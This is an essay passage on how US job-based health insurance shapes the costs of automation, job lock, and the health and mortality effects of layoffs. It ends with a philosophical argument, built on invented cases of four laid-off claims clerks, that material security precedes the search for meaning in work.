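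Earlier research is mixed. Katherine Baicker and Amitabh Chandra found in 2006 that higher premiums reduced employment. But when the ACA raised premiums, according to *How Does Health Insurance Affect Firm Employment and Performance?*, the firms most affected moved work from full-time staff to part-time, temporary and seasonal workers whom their plans didn't cover, so a worker moved into one of those jobs would stay employed but lose the insurance.

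Expensive insurance probably causes some people to lose their jobs. The two strongest studies examine price increases with unrelated causes and reach estimates of similar size. In both, the job losses fall mainly on people with low or middle incomes.

### Whether expensive insurance encourages automation

Suppose an insurer can buy software that does one clerk's work for $90,000 a year. The clerk earns $70,000 and the employer's share of the family plan is $19,800, so the clerk costs $89,800, slightly less than the software. The next year the employer's share rises by 5 percent to about $20,800. The clerk now costs $90,800, so the software is cheaper, though neither the software nor the clerk's work has changed.

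If the employer could cut the clerk's wage by $1,000, the clerk would again be the cheaper choice. In the Finkelstein model, wages always adjust this way, so a higher premium never gives a firm a reason to automate. Real employers rarely cut pay outright, though they can hold back raises. The incentive to automate therefore depends on how much of the premium comes out of wages, and Cutler and the Finkelstein team disagree about that amount.

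There is little direct evidence on whether higher premiums lead employers to invest in technology. Gao and her colleagues found that a 1 percent increase in premiums was associated with a 1 to 2 percent rise in information technology spending per employee. Part of that rise occurs because a smaller workforce raises spending per employee even if the total budget stays the same. But a 1 percent increase in premiums reduces the workforce by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent, too little to explain all of it.

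There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. IT budgets include laptops, security and repairs, and the data don't show whether any of the spending replaced a worker. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Firms in the study spent about $7,000 per employee on technology, so premiums that are 10 percent higher would add $700 to $1,400 to that. The higher premiums themselves would cost about $680 for each person on the plan, so a firm under pressure from insurance costs would be spending a similar sum again on technology.

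By contrast, a 2021 paper by Tong, which Gao and her colleagues discuss, found that public companies with rising health costs cut spending on equipment and research, especially when they were short of money. Both results could be true, since a firm might spend more on office software while postponing a new factory. But they leave it unclear whether expensive insurance speeds up automation overall.

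All of these data predate current AI systems, which can do far more of an office worker's job than the software of the 2010s could. As such software gets cheaper, more jobs will approach the point where a small change in the cost of employing someone decides whether the employer automates the job. The premium would then matter more in decisions about a clerk than in decisions about an actuary, because it is a larger share of the cost of employing the clerk. This is a reasonable expectation, but nobody has measured it yet.

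### Job lock

Economists use the term "job lock" for staying in a job only to keep its health insurance. Job lock is hard to measure because jobs with insurance are usually better in other ways, which also makes people less likely to leave.

In *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (1994), Brigitte Madrian used a 1987 national survey to compare insured workers who had no other source of coverage with those who could also rely on another plan, such as a spouse's. If insurance ties people to their jobs, an effect called job lock, it should hold back the first group more. Madrian estimated that job lock cut the share of insured workers who quit each year from 16 to 12 percent.

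Kanika Kapur (1998) reanalyzed the same survey, corrected perceived flaws in the method, and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Jonathan Gruber and Madrian (1994) studied COBRA and similar state laws, and found that men changed jobs more often once these were in force. Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo (2014) studied Tennessee, which removed about 170,000 adults from its public insurance program in 2005. Many of them found jobs, particularly jobs with health benefits.

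There is fairly good evidence that insurance affects whether and where people work, but the size of the effect is disputed. These studies all describe the system before 2014, when an insurer could turn down an individual applicant with diabetes or refuse to pay for treating it. The ACA ended both practices, which were the main reason for the strongest form of job lock.

The cost of replacing job-based insurance can still make it hard to quit. A family of four just above the income limit for tax credits would pay about $16,500 more a year in premiums if it gave up an average job-based plan to start a business. Leaving was much cheaper while the enhanced credits lasted, so their expiry probably brought back some job lock.

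The most recent figures come from a survey that the West Health-Gallup Center published in July 2026. Axios' *Health insurance traps a quarter of U.S. workers in unwanted jobs* reports that almost a quarter of workers who rely on job-based insurance, or about 23 million people, were staying in a job they didn't want in order to keep their coverage. Gallup surveyed 5,660 adults between October 27 and December 22, 2025, and the result is based on the 2,322 who had a job and relied mainly on employer coverage. *1 in 4 workers stay in unwanted jobs for health coverage* (Olsen, 2026) reports that more people are in this position than before.

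| Group | Share staying in an unwanted job for the insurance |
|---|---|
| Men | 20% |
| Women | 30% |
| No chronic condition | 17% |
| One or more chronic conditions | 29% |
| Three or more chronic conditions | 41% |
| Medical debt in the household | 44% |
| Health care is a major financial burden | 48% |

Madrian also estimated a reduction of a quarter, but the two figures measure different things. She estimated that insurance kept 4 in every 100 insured workers from leaving their jobs in a given year. Gallup counted everyone who said they were staying for the insurance, including people who might not have found another job or might have stayed for the salary anyway. The number of people whom insurance alone keeps in place is probably well below 23 million. The differences between groups are more informative, because people who need more medical care are more likely to feel stuck, which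 is the pattern real job lock would produce.

### Waiting for the software to arrive

People who expect software to take over their jobs usually do best to look for new ones before the layoff. A claims clerk at an insurer, for example, still has a salary, recent experience and time to turn down a bad offer. Once the insurer closes the department, dozens of colleagues with the same skills will be applying for the same jobs.

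Job lock discourages the clerk from leaving. The clerk's obvious options are training for another trade, joining a smaller firm that is hiring, or becoming self-employed, and any of them may mean giving up a plan that covers four people. Even a new job with good insurance can come with a new deductible and a waiting period before coverage starts. A worker who resigns to retrain also generally gets no unemployment insurance.

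Job-based insurance also weakens the clerk's position inside the firm. Employees get better terms partly because they can leave, so a manager who knows that someone needs the insurance has less reason to offer a raise, a transfer or paid training. The clerk may end up helping to set up the software and correct its mistakes for the same pay, because refusing could mean losing the family's coverage. No study has tested this for workers at risk of automation. But the finding that premium increases cut employment mainly in places with low unemployment fits the idea that workers with few alternatives absorb more of the cost.

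Staying can make sense. Many jobs that software could affect will survive, and a clerk who leaves early gives up any severance pay and unemployment insurance. Someone whose skills are worth much less elsewhere may do better to collect the higher salary while it lasts. Job lock distorts this decision by making it depend as much on a child's asthma or a spouse's prescriptions as on the job's prospects.

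Job-based insurance also affects who is still there when the layoffs come. Workers who are healthy, or who have a spouse with a good plan, can leave when the first rumors start. If the Gallup answers reflect what people do, those with several chronic conditions are the most likely to stay until they are laid off. They will then lose their pay and insurance together, and a gap in coverage will do them the most harm.

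## What job loss does to health and survival

A layoff can damage health in three main ways. People who lose their insurance may put off seeing a doctor or stop filling prescriptions. People with less money may cut back on food or heating, or move to worse housing. The shock of the layoff and the months of uncertainty afterward cause stress, which strains the heart and leads some people to drink more or use drugs.

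The claims clerk could face all of these in the same month. If the clerk has a heart attack a year later, nobody can tell whether the cause was losing coverage for blood pressure pills, the lower income or the sleepless nights. Researchers can only look for patterns across thousands of people, and each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Cause of harm | What to expect if it matters most |
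|---|---|
| Lost medical care | Harm builds up slowly, falls mainly on people who lose insurance, and largely disappears where everyone has coverage |
| Lost income | Harm grows with the size of the pay cut and lasts as long as the pay cut does |
| Stress | Harm appears at once, even among people who are still insured, and includes mental illness, suicide and deaths from alcohol or drugs |

The patterns overlap. Workers who take the largest pay cuts often lose good insurance as well, and worrying about money is itself stressful.

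### Deaths among men who lost steady jobs

In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter extended the Pennsylvania research on lost earnings to deaths. They matched the state's pay records to Social Security death records up to 2006 and followed 21,573 men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. Using the earnings study's definition of job loss, 7,256 of these men lost their jobs between 1980 and 1986. The table shows annual deaths per 1,000 men.

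| Period | Displaced men | Other men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–93 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 40% |
| 1994–99 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 2000–06 | 11.9 | 10.3 | 16% |

The table leaves out much of the early harm, because many of the layoffs came several years before 1987. After adjusting for age and earlier pay, Sullivan and von Wachter estimated that displaced men were 50 to 100 percent more likely to die in the year after the layoff than they would otherwise have been. Twenty years later, their risk was still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 fewer years.

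Few men of this age die in any one year, so even a doubling of the risk means fewer than four extra deaths per 1,000 men. The smaller long-run increase probably leads to more lost years of life in total, because it continues into the ages when many more people die.

Employers may lay off workers who are already ill, which would make displacement look more dangerous than it is. To check for this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at firms that had mass layoffs with everyone at stable firms, as the research on lost earnings did. The results were similar once they adjusted for the share of men who left. They also excluded men who died in the year of a mass layoff, because a worker who dies disappears from the payroll and would look displaced. Excluding them probably makes the estimates too low, since the risk is highest right after the layoff.

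The pay cut appears to explain much of the long-run increase in the death rate. Among these men, 10 percent lower pay in the 1970s went with a death rate about 5 percent higher in later years. Displacement cut long-run pay by 15 to 20 percent, which would predict a death rate 7.5 to 10 percent higher, or 50 to 75 percent of the long-run increase. Less regular pay could account for about another fifth.

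This calculation assumes that low pay causes early death, but poor health also causes low pay. In a study of Swedish lottery winners that Sullivan and von Wachter discuss, adjusting for people's initial health weakened the link between pay and mortality by about a third. A similar correction here would reduce the share explained by lost pay to between a third and a half. But men from industries and employers where a layoff usually meant a larger pay cut also had larger increases in mortality, which is harder to explain by individual illness.

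The Pennsylvania records don't include insurance information. A steelworker who moved to a lower-paid job may also have lost a good health plan, so lost medical care could explain part of the apparent effect of pay. Men displaced at 60 or later had almost no lasting increase in mortality, and they were close to qualifying for Social Security, company pensions and Medicare. Because these benefits replace pay and insurance at about the same time, the finding fits both the income and the medical care explanations.

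These results come from men in one state during a severe recession. Too few women had such long-lasting jobs at the time to make a reliable estimate for them. Sullivan and von Wachter acknowledge that the average displaced worker may fare somewhat better.

### Illness in the first two years

Death records don't show how people's health changed before they died. *Short-run Effects of Job Loss on Health Conditions* (Schaller and Stevens, 2014) used a government survey that interviews people five times over two years about their health, insurance and medical care. From 1996 to 2011 the survey included 9,892 people who lost a job involuntarily and 91,459 who did not. Schaller and Stevens tracked how each person's health changed after the job loss and allowed for the possibility that people in poor health were already getting worse.

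After losing a job, people were more likely to describe their health as fair or poor. They also reported worse mental health, including more depression and anxiety. Schaller and Stevens found no clear increase in diabetes, arthritis, high blood pressure or high cholesterol.

The share of people with any insurance fell by 9.9 percentage points, but job losers as a whole did not use noticeably less medical care. Those whose insurance had come from the lost job did see doctors less often and fill fewer prescriptions, yet their health did not decline more than that of other job losers.

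This is fairly strong evidence that stress causes most of the harm people notice in the first two years. It is much weaker evidence about the long-run effect of missing medical care. Untreated high blood pressure can take many years to cause a stroke, and someone who has stopped seeing a doctor won't have a new illness diagnosed. People with job-based insurance also tend to have better-paid jobs and more savings, which may have hidden some of the damage from losing coverage.

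### Robots and deaths in American counties

The Pennsylvania men and the people in the survey lost their jobs for many reasons. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani provide the most direct evidence on automation in *Death by Robots* (2022). They combined data on the spread of industrial robots from 1993 to 2007 with county death records. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they used a measure of robot adoption designed to be independent of local conditions.

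Each additional robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and about four more per 100,000 women of the same age. For men, this was an increase of about 1.5 percent, since more than 500 per 100,000 American men that age died each year. The robot boom added roughly one robot per thousand workers nationally. If the local estimates apply to the whole country, that means around 2,500 more deaths a year in this age group by 2007.

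The additional deaths came from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease, in proportions that varied by age and sex. Losing medical care is unlikely to cause homicides, but it could contribute to overdoses and suicides if people lose treatment for addiction or depression. Deaths from heart disease are consistent with all three explanations.

Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien estimated in their brief *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability* that automation could account for 12 percent of the rise in overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007. The effects were largest for men aged 30 to 54 in counties with many factory jobs. Automation was also responsible for one in ten overdose deaths among women in those counties, according to *Automation of Jobs Fuels Overdose Deaths*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College.

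The brief also shows that people who lost their incomes applied for public benefits. Automation could explain 22 percent of the rise in applications between 2000 and 2007 for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are disabled or old, and 12 percent of the rise for Social Security Disability Insurance, which covers disabled people with a work record. These programs are among the few ways a working-age adult can get both a monthly payment and public health insurance without a job. But the number of people receiving benefits did not rise, because most of the additional applicants did not meet the criteria.

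Among middle-aged men, robots caused fewer suicides and overdose deaths in states with more generous Medicaid and unemployment insurance, according to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Overdose deaths and suicides rose more in states with lower minimum wages or with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by banning contracts that require workers to pay union fees. The Boston College center says Medicaid helped because states with generous programs used some of the money for drug treatment.

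These comparisons between states are weaker evidence than the main result because states with generous Medicaid programs often have higher incomes and more college graduates. Counties with more graduates and stronger community ties also had fewer additional overdose deaths, which could explain some of the apparent effect of Medicaid. The role of opioid supply is unclear. In the earlier brief, automation raised overdose deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, but the group's later results suggested the opposite.

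The study also can't show whether the people who died had lost their jobs. Some may have kept working for less pay, or may have been relatives of someone whose factory had closed.

### Countries where everyone has medical care

Norway's public health system covers all residents whether or not they work, so if lost medical care caused most of the harm, workers exposed to automation there should be about as healthy as anyone else. In *Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway* (2021), Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Skirbekk followed 416,003 men and 376,413 women aged 33 to 52 who were employed in 2003. They scored each person's occupation by how much routine work it involved, because routine tasks are the easiest for machines and cheaper foreign labor to take over. They then checked who had a job or a disability pension in 2018, and who had died by 2019.

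Researchers compared people in average occupations with people whose occupations were one standard deviation more routine, a moderately large difference. Men in the more routine jobs were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be working 15 years later and 1.9 points more likely to have a disability pension. Mortality was 6.7 percent higher for men in these jobs and 5.5 percent higher for women.

Men who take routine jobs may already differ from other men. For instance, they tend to have less education, and adjusting for age, education and family status cut the mortality gap almost in half. Bratsberg and colleagues also compared 186,369 men with their brothers, who had largely the same upbringing and similar genes. The brother with the more routine job was more likely to die, by about the same margin as in the main estimate. The estimate for sisters was similar to that for women overall, but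 too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Even so, the Norwegian study doesn't measure job loss. Routine work can wear people out, and a brother who was less healthy at 20 may have ended up in a more routine job. A second measure, based on how likely computers were to take over each occupation, gave similar results for men but no meaningful effect for women.

Automation can also affect people who keep their jobs. Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, found that after Norwegian manufacturers bought industrial robots, workers who stayed took about 1.7 more days of sick leave. Manual workers with routine tasks took about five more days, mostly because of muscle and joint problems, while office workers took no more than before. The increase may reflect more repetitive or faster work. Norwegian employees can take sick leave at full pay for up to a year. But research elsewhere has found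 that robots improve health by taking over dangerous tasks.

The three mortality estimates look very different in size, mainly because they describe different groups.

| Study | Who the estimate describes | Increase in mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Men who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania | 50–100% at first, 10–15% after 20 years |
| O'Brien and colleagues | All men aged 45 to 54 in areas with one more robot per thousand workers | About 1.5% |
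| Bratsberg and colleagues | Norwegian men in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average | 6.7% |

The 1.5 percent is an average over a whole population, and most of the men in it never worked near a robot. The figure therefore doesn't show that automation is less dangerous than other causes of layoffs, or that Norwegian workers suffer more than Americans.

Studies of people who lost their jobs offer a fairer comparison between countries. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men with steady work, estimates that losing a job because the firm closed raised the risk of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points. Nearly everyone in the Netherlands has health insurance, whether or not they have a job. In Pennsylvania in 1987–93, the raw gap in the risk of dying between displaced and other men was about 0.7 points over five years. But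 older men die at higher rates, so the same number of extra deaths is a smaller proportional increase for them.

In research that Sullivan and von Wachter review, Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed had higher mortality for up to four years, but a Finnish study found no such effect. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run among Swedish men and women who lost their jobs. This increase looks more like an effect of stress than of missing medical care.

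Universal coverage therefore does not remove the harm of losing a job, though the harm seems smaller on average in Europe. Schaller and Stevens point out that coverage may not be the reason, because many European countries also have more generous unemployment benefits and smaller losses of pay. In China, where insurance varies more between workers, *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) found that robots were associated with worse health among manufacturing workers, and that medical insurance reduced the harm.

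### Why fewer Americans died during the Great Recession

*Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that the recession of 2007 to 2009, when millions of Americans lost their jobs, lowered mortality. The study compared areas where unemployment rose sharply with areas where it rose less, and estimated that each additional percentage point of unemployment cut an area's death rate by 0.5 percent. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3 percent fall in mortality that lasted at least ten years. In a survey of more than 300 experts, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and 27 percent predicted that it had lowered it.

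About three-quarters of the avoided deaths were among people aged 65 and over, whose incomes the recession hardly affected, so most of the people who benefited were not workers. Finkelstein and her colleagues found that cleaner air was an important cause, because factories and traffic produce less pollution in a slump. Cleaner air could explain between a fifth and all of the fall in deaths. All of the benefit went to people with a high school diploma or less.

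Deaths can fall overall even while displaced workers die at higher rates. For example, if 5 percent of people under 65 lose steady jobs and their risk of dying rises by half, deaths under 65 rise by 2.5 percent. Only about a quarter of all deaths occur before 65, so total deaths rise by about 0.6 percent. If cleaner air also reduces everyone's risk by 3 percent, total deaths fall by about 2.4 percent, but this reduction does little to offset the displaced workers' 50 percent increase in risk.

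Sullivan and von Wachter add that a recession costs the average worker little lifetime income and may bring some extra free time, whereas a displaced worker loses a large part of future pay and usually goes back to working just as many hours. Their results also cover decades after a layoff, while most research on recessions looks at deaths during the slump.

The recession estimate compares areas with one another, so it misses anything that affected the whole country, such as the stress of the stock market crash. It also doesn't follow individuals who lost their jobs.

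In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) have since studied a different kind of economic shock, the 1994 North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which exposed some American industries to competition from Mexico. In an area with average exposure, annual mortality was 0.68 percent higher over the next 15 years. Men who were 25 to 44 when the agreement began had the largest increase in mortality and also lost an unusually large share of jobs.

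When trade reduced the share of people with jobs by one percentage point, mortality rose by about 1.5 percent. When the recession reduced that share by the same amount, mortality fell by about 0.5 percent. Finkelstein and her colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of jobs lost. Most jobs lost to trade were in manufacturing, and recessions also raised mortality in areas where they mainly eliminated factory jobs. Mortality fell where the lost jobs were in other industries.

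Finkelstein and her colleagues found that the overall share of people with health insurance did not fall in the areas most exposed to NAFTA, so lost coverage is unlikely to explain most of the extra deaths there. However, more people aged 45 to 64 got Medicare, probably by qualifying for disability benefits, which may have hidden some losses of job-based coverage. About half of the extra deaths were among people aged 65 and over, most of them women and particularly widows. The researchers suspect that some of them had depended on money from children or grandchildren who lost their jobs.

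These results are a poor guide to what happens when software replaces office workers. Based on them, we would expect deaths to fall, because insurance claims offices are not factories. But much of the fall in deaths during recessions seems to come from cleaner air, and closing a claims department does little to reduce pollution. Automated jobs are also unlikely to come back, so losing them is more like a factory closure than a temporary slump.

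### How much Medicaid lowers mortality

The strongest recent evidence that insurance itself saves lives comes from the expansion of Medicaid. In a 2025 study, Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer compared low-income adults in US states that expanded the program with those in states that did not. They found that expansion raised enrollment by 12 percentage points and lowered mortality by 2.5 percent. If the whole reduction came from people who enrolled because of the expansion, their risk of dying fell by about 21 percent (2.5 divided by 0.12).

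Medicaid expansion saved about 27,400 lives from 2010 to 2022 and could have prevented another 12,800 deaths if every state had adopted it, according to UChicago News' *New research shows Medicaid expansion reduced mortality low income adults*. Younger adults accounted for nearly half of the years of life saved because they had more years left to live. The benefit also grew over time. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* shows mortality still falling seven years after expansion, which may be because treating long-term illnesses prevents later deaths.

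Brian Blase and Michael Cannon objected that the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment, which used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid, did not show a reduction in deaths. A lottery is normally better evidence than a comparison of states, but this experiment was too small to confirm or rule out a one-fifth reduction in deaths. Wyse and Meyer replied, in a letter quoted in The Bulwark's *One Big Deadly Bill*, that only about 70 of the 9,000 new enrollees died. If Medicaid had prevented a fifth of deaths, about 18 more people would have died without it, and chance alone can easily change a count of 70 by 16 or so.

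Tradeoffs' *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly* (2025) describes a second study, published that month in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that also links Medicaid to lower mortality. Amitabh Chandra, a Harvard economist who worked on neither study, said the two together show that restricting access would save money but lead to more deaths.

Wyse and Meyer's estimate allows a rough guess at how much of the harm from displacement comes from lost insurance. If gaining Medicaid cuts the risk of dying by 21 percent, losing insurance might raise it by about 27 percent, enough to reverse that cut. Schaller and Zerpa estimate that losing a job reduced the chance of having insurance by about 16 percentage points before 2014 and about 10 points since. Lost insurance would then have raised displaced workers' average risk of dying by about 4 percent before 2014 and just under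 3 percent since.

In Pennsylvania, mortality among displaced men was 10 to 15 percent higher in the long run and far higher in the first year. By this estimate, lost insurance could explain perhaps a third of the long-run increase if people who lost coverage never regained it. Most do regain it, so the real share is probably smaller. The estimate assumes that insurance matters as much to displaced workers as to new Medicaid enrollees, who were poorer and may have been sicker. It could also be too low for the Pennsylvania men, because steel and other factory jobs often came with good health plans.

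The risk also differs from person to person, which averages don't show. A healthy 30-year-old who goes two months without insurance probably faces very little added danger, while someone with diabetes or heart disease who stays uninsured for years could face much more.

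## Whether material security comes before meaning

Losing a job harms people's health even in countries where they keep their medical care, so lost insurance can't account for all the harm. A job also gives people purpose, company and a structured day. Many philosophers and economists who write about automation treat the loss of these things as the deeper problem. They usually assume that people without jobs will have enough to live on, which a laid-off American can't count on.

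### What writers about meaning assume

The British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in advancing countries would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. He expected machines to save labor faster than the economy could find new uses for it, but thought this "technological unemployment" would be temporary. He then supposed that people were on average eight times better off and asked what they would do with their freedom. He dreaded the change, because people would have to give up within a few decades habits bred into them over countless generations.

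Average output per person in the United States is now about seven times its 1929 level, within the range Keynes predicted, but a family can still lose its pay and its health insurance in the same week. Keynes expected people to escape economic necessity group by group, and he thought those who had escaped would still have good reason to pursue wealth for others.

In *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), the philosopher John Danaher names two problems that automation raises, how to share the gains and what people will do with their lives, and sets the first aside to concentrate on the second. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) argues that people would do well to withdraw from paid work into a life of games, friends and family. He acknowledges that people are free to pursue meaning only if they are not "left starving and destitute", so his case needs a basic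 income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, or something similar. He also remarks that today a person without a job will probably end up destitute.

The economist Daniel Susskind distinguishes the "economic problem" of providing people with an income from the "meaning problem" of what replaces work at the center of their lives. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he compares a basic income with a job guarantee, under which the government employs people whom the labor market doesn't. He considers them roughly equal solutions to the economic problem, so the choice between them depends on whether people can find meaning outside paid work.

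Neither policy would solve the economic problem in the United States unless it came with medical coverage. A basic income of $1,000 a month per adult would give a two-adult household $2,000 a month, but keeping an average family health plan through COBRA costs $2,406 a month.

Some writers treat material security as the goal rather than the starting point. The philosopher Manuel Delaflor, in *There is no post-work society, only a post-survival one*, wants society to guarantee everyone food, shelter, healthcare and energy. People would then work for ambition, meaning and status.

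It is reasonable to set material security aside to study meaning, but conclusions about a world where everyone has enough may not apply to a claims clerk in Texas whose health insurance ends on Friday.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that security comes first has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can find the non-monetary goods of work outside a job.
2. Finding them there takes time, money, health and freedom from urgent need.
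3. Where pay and medical coverage come through a job, losing the job takes these things away.
4. Under such a system, therefore, the first question that losing a job raises is one of material security, and the question of meaning comes after it.

In *The goods of work (other than money!)* (2016), the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog name four goods of work: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community, and gaining recognition from others. They call work a "privileged context" for these goods because most people have no independent income and spend so much time at work that they have few chances to find them elsewhere. They don't claim that only a job can provide them.

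In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, the political philosophers Caleb Althorpe and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examine five benefits of work: income, excellence, community, meaningfulness and social contribution. They argue that the first four are tied to work only because people spend so much of their lives there. If machines did most of the work, people could still train as athletes, and could find community among friends or in a religious organization. But they add that something like a basic income must arrive along with the machines.

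So the philosophers who defend the first premise already accept much of the second. Playing in an amateur orchestra takes an instrument, a free evening every week and good enough health to turn up. A clerk who has just been laid off may spend the hours this frees on job applications, insurance forms and calls to a clinic.

The third premise is about institutions, and how far it holds varies from person to person. Nearly everyone who loses a job loses pay, but some people keep their medical coverage or never had any. The premise is only partly true in Germany, where workers who draw unemployment benefits stay insured.

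### What "first" can mean

The conclusion that material security comes before meaning is ambiguous. It could mean that security comes earlier in time, that it matters more, or that meaning depends on it. Security could come earlier or be a condition for meaning without mattering more. For example, a parent may care more about a child's education than about this month's rent and still pay the rent first.

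Keynes put security first in time, saying the struggle for subsistence had so far been the human race's "primary, most pressing problem". But he called the use of freedom humanity's "real" and "permanent" problem, which suggests he thought it mattered more in the end.

The premises directly support only one of these senses. If people need money and health to find new sources of meaning, security is a condition for meaning, but this alone doesn't make it more important. Something that people want only as a means is worth no more than what it leads to. Security is also valuable in itself, since medical care can keep a child alive, but that is a separate reason to value it.

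### Four people who lose the same job

Suppose an insurer replaces its claims department with software and lays off four colleagues on the same day. The four differ only in what happens to them after the layoff. Each had worked there for 15 years, earned $70,000 a year, taken pride in the work and eaten lunch at the same table.

| | Income after the layoff | Medical coverage | May take another job |
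|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Guaranteed, enough to live on | Guaranteed | Yes |
| Paul | Savings and a wife's salary | His wife's plan | Yes |
| Nina | Unemployment insurance | None arranged, and a son with severe asthma | Yes |
| Victor | Full salary until retirement | The old plan | No |

Because the guarantee already gives Ruth material security, she can turn straight to the question of meaning, starting with what to do on Monday morning. She may miss her colleagues badly, but she can look for another job because she wants one, volunteer, or learn to build boats.

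Paul's one urgent task is to join his wife's health plan before the deadline. After that he can turn down a bad offer, take a course or try a different trade. He has to think about security and meaning together, and his savings determine how long he can do so. The couple also depends on one employer now, so a second layoff would leave them much worse off.

Nina's unemployment insurance wouldn't cover the price of an average family plan under COBRA. A public program would probably insure her son, but she would still have to find that out, apply, and check whether his specialist accepts the new insurance, all while looking for work. If the first job she is offered is at a reception desk with no health plan, she may have to take it.

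Nina's case shows why it can be misleading to say that meaning comes later. She will take a job out of need, before she has had a chance to consider what would make work meaningful to her, and that job will determine what skills she uses and whom she spends her days with, perhaps for years. Gheaus and Herzog have a related worry about employment agencies that cut off people's benefits if they don't find a job. They argue that agencies should give some weight to which goods of work a person wants, instead of steering everyone toward any job that pays.

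Victor's contract pays his full salary and keeps his family insured on the condition that he never takes another job. Some employers already pay departing staff to stay away from competitors for a few months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* that companies may one day be able to pay employees long after they stop providing economic value, though he doesn't propose to stop them from working elsewhere. Victor is as secure as he was before, but he has lost the work he was good at, the people he saw every day and his standing as someone with a job, so security isn't enough to replace what a job provides.

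We can compare the losses by asking who would trade places. Nina would almost certainly trade with Victor, and he would be foolish to agree. When a child's medicine is at stake, security matters more. But Paul wants to work again, so he might well refuse Victor's contract, even though it pays far more than Paul's savings will. Research that Susskind reviews also suggests that some people accept lower pay to work for a cause they value. The value of more money and insurance seems to depend on how much of them a person already has.

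These judgments are about invented people, so they can clarify the argument but can't show how common each situation is. Ruth and Nina lost the same work and the same friends, and they face different first questions only because Ruth has a guarantee and Nina doesn't.

### People find meaning in hardship

One objection is that people don't need security to find purpose, since they have found it in poverty, illness and war. Nina may find more purpose in caring for her son than she found in insurance claims. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, whether or not it is paid, and by that definition raising a child is work. Nina has the least security of the four, but she still has the one good that Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think people can't get without working.

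Other sources of meaning, such as music or a long friendship, may cost very little. Knell and Rüther (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work*, argue that a life without paid work loses some specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. They look to various kinds of social work and more passive ways of relating to meaningful things.

The objection is right that people can find meaning without material security. But security gives them a choice among sources of meaning, some of which depend on it more than others. Excellence usually takes years of sustained effort, which is hard to manage between emergencies, whereas friendship may survive a bad year and even deepen. Nina didn't choose to become her son's full-time nurse, while Ruth can decide how to spend her time.

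The objection is also not a reason to leave people in need. A parent who found great purpose in raising money for a child's treatment would still rather have had insurance that covered it.

### Earning one's own security

A second objection is that security and meaning can't be put in order because work provides them together. In the encyclopedia article *Work, philosophy of*, Arneson (1998) reports that some theorists count meeting the norm of self-support among the goods of work, alongside pay and friendly contact. Gheaus and Herzog note that a high salary can also earn a person the regard of others. A monthly government payment would buy the same groceries, but it wouldn't let the clerk say "I provide for my family."

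The sociologist Hartmut Rosa, as the philosopher Lucas Scripter reports in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026), argues that culture pushes unemployed people who depend on the welfare state to see themselves as "freeloaders". The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Susskind quotes, believes that good jobs give people purpose and that redistribution doesn't. On Acemoglu's view, a good new job would restore both Nina's income and her self-respect, so there would be no need to ask whether security or meaning comes first.

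A good job would be the best outcome for Nina, but she needs her son's medicine before she finds one. People can also have self-support without security, or security without self-support. Someone who supports a family on two part-time jobs without insurance isn't secure, while Victor is secure but doesn't support himself by working. The objection shows that a guarantee wouldn't provide self-support, but it doesn't show that the guarantee can wait.

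People are also flexible about what counts as supporting themselves. Few retired Americans seem ashamed to draw Social Security, since they paid into it for decades. Public money pays for part of job-based insurance through the tax exclusion, yet workers generally regard the insurance as earned. People may accept a guarantee more easily if it resembles these arrangements.

Depending on a job for security can also damage the other goods the job provides. Gheaus and Herzog point out that leaving is hard for someone with a family, a mortgage and roots in a community, and in the United States job lock makes it harder. A clerk who can't afford to leave may put up with a manager who humiliates the staff, and so lose community and recognition at work long before the job is automated.

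### Attachments that don't transfer

Scripter makes the most serious objection to the idea that people can find the goods of work elsewhere. Scripter accepts that work doesn't have to be a main source of meaning and that there may be better ones. The argument is about a transitional period, when many people have lost their jobs to machines but many others still work.

During such a period, a job matters partly because of the society around it. Someone without a job loses more in a society where work organizes the week and people judge each other by what they do than in one where nobody has a job. Scripter draws here on the philosophers Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who argue that employers let people contribute to society on a scale they couldn't manage alone. For example, a claims clerk needs an insurer to have claims to settle.

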